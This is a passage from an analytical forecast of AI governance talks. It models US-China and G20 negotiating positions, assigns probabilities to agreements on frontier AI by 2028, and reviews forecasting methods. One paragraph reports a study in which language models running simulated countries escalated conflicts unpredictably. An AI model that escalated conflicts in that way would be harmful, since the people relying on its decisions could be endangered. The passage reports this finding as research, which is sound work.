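On a scale of joint restraint, the existing incident channel might stand at 10, advance notice of large training runs at 30, limits or delays on some development at 50, and a verified halt at 100. The reversion point is 10, because the channel survives if further talks fail. If the United States is at 15 and China at 30, the veto-player limit is 20, since the United States would prefer the existing channel to anything higher. That limit falls short of advance notice. The mean of the two positions is about 23. Both governments would have to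 be at 30 or above to accept a deal at 50.

Optimists can point to how quickly the American position has changed. The administration rejected global governance in June and agreed to the dialogue and the channel in September, and by 20 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was announcing the understanding on military decisions. If officials on both sides come to fear losing control of their own systems, each side would have a reason to slow down whether or not it trusted the other, and an agreement would need less verification.

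The pessimistic case rests on the two governments' promises, none of which limits what a company may build. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that nobody has defined which incidents would trigger the channel or what each side would tell the other, and that Trump has called beating China the main thing that matters in AI. The U.S. administration has not published its rules for reviewing American models, so it is also some way from letting Chinese officials inspect them.

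This reference estimates a 10 percent chance that the two governments will announce an agreement to limit or delay frontier AI development by the end of 2028. The estimate is the product of a 30 percent chance that the American position reaches 30, a 60 percent chance that China then agrees, and a 50 percent chance that they find enough verification or decide to do without it, which gives 9 percent. The first of these probabilities is the most uncertain, and doubling it would double the forecast.

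A wider agreement is more likely to grow out of a two-state deal than to replace one. States with no frontier developers would have little to give up by joining later. Starting with a large conference would give every participant a veto again before anyone had worked out how to verify compliance.

For the CCW's work on autonomous weapons, the chance of a binding protocol by the end of 2028 stays at 5 percent.

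### Other ways to forecast these talks

At Paris, the average forecast of 38 experts was closer to the outcome than any spatial model's. A forecaster could repeat the exercise for the Compact by asking negotiators and researchers to predict where the final text will fall on the four scales above. Experts can also account for factors the models leave out, such as the favours governments owe each other.

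Prediction markets let people buy a contract that pays a dollar if an event happens, so its price serves as a probability. Their best-known record is in elections. Joyce Berg, Forrest Nelson and Thomas Rietz found that the Iowa Electronic Markets came closer to the result than 74 percent of the polls in five American presidential elections. Treaties give forecasters less practice, and distant, unlikely ones are hard for a market to price accurately. If a pacing treaty by 2028 has a true chance of 1 percent but trades at 3 cents, someone betting against it pays 97 cents to receive a dollar two years later if there is no treaty. That return is about 1.5 percent a year, so unless the market pays interest, few people will bother to correct the price.

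Forecasting platforms average many people's probabilities without trading, so they avoid that problem. But a forecast's score still depends on what counts as agreement, as it did for the first AI agreements. A question about whether governments promise outside experts access to frontier models would therefore be more useful than one about whether the G20 adopts the Compact, though fewer people might answer it.

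Language models can make forecasts from news articles. In 2024 Danny Halawi and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, built a system that searched for articles, reasoned about them and averaged several answers. On questions that closed after the models' training ended, it had a Brier score of 0.179, compared with 0.149 for human crowds on forecasting platforms (lower is better). Its models are now several generations old, so the gap is weak evidence of how well models from late 2026 would do.

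A current language model can't be tested fairly on Copenhagen, Paris or the November 2026 weapons talks if its training data include the results. It has to forecast talks that are still open, so building a track record will be slow. Language models may be more useful for preparing the inputs. The Paris team read 185 submissions by hand, but a model could score each one many times with differently worded instructions. The spread of scores would show how much a forecast depends on the person coding the positions.

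Researchers also let language models negotiate with each other. In 2022 Meta's Cicero, a system built for the board game Diplomacy, ranked in the top 10 percent of participants who had played more than one game in an online league, which shows skill at bargaining under fixed rules with known goals. In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues gave five language models control of simulated countries and found that all of them tended to escalate conflicts in ways that were hard to predict. Neither result measures how well a simulation forecasts a real conference.

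A simulated Russian delegate would also lack the instruction from Moscow that decided the wording in Geneva. Simulations might still reveal packages the parties have overlooked. To use them as forecasts, researchers would need to run them many times and publish the share of runs that end in agreement before the summit.

### Probabilities and the results that would count against the models

| Event | By | Probability on 7 December 2026 |
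|---|---|---|
| The Miami declaration commits members to independent checks on frontier AI | 31 December 2026 | 3% |
| All G20 members adopt a text saying that humans must keep control of AI | 31 December 2027 | 50% |
| All G20 members promise outside experts access to the most capable models | 31 December 2027 | 5% |
| Britain issues a Compact with other members but without the United States | 31 December 2027 | 20% |
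| The United States and China announce limits or delays on frontier AI development | 31 December 2028 | 10% |
| The CCW adopts a binding protocol on autonomous weapons | 31 December 2028 | 5% |

The 50 percent forecast gets the same score whatever happens, so it cannot show much skill. The forecast on access is a better test, because its Brier score would be 0.90 if all members made the promise.

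Such a promise would also be the clearest evidence against the veto-player model, unless the American position had visibly changed before the final talks. It would put independent checks at 50, and the model allows 20. A complete failure would count against the model too, because the model implies that there are texts every member should prefer to no agreement. In the two-state talks, an agreement to delay new AI models would refute the veto-player model if Washington had still publicly opposed any limit shortly before.

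A text that all members accept but that leaves out independent checks altogether would count against the median and the mean with extra weight for the great powers, because both forecasts would be at least 30 points too high. A text with a sentence that only welcomes outside tests would score 25, which is within ten points of both forecasts and of the veto-player limit. This is probably the most likely result if there is a text, and it would not show which model is better.

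Two people who did not make these forecasts should independently score the final text on the scales printed here. If their scores for an element differ by more than ten points, the Compact cannot show which model forecast that element better.
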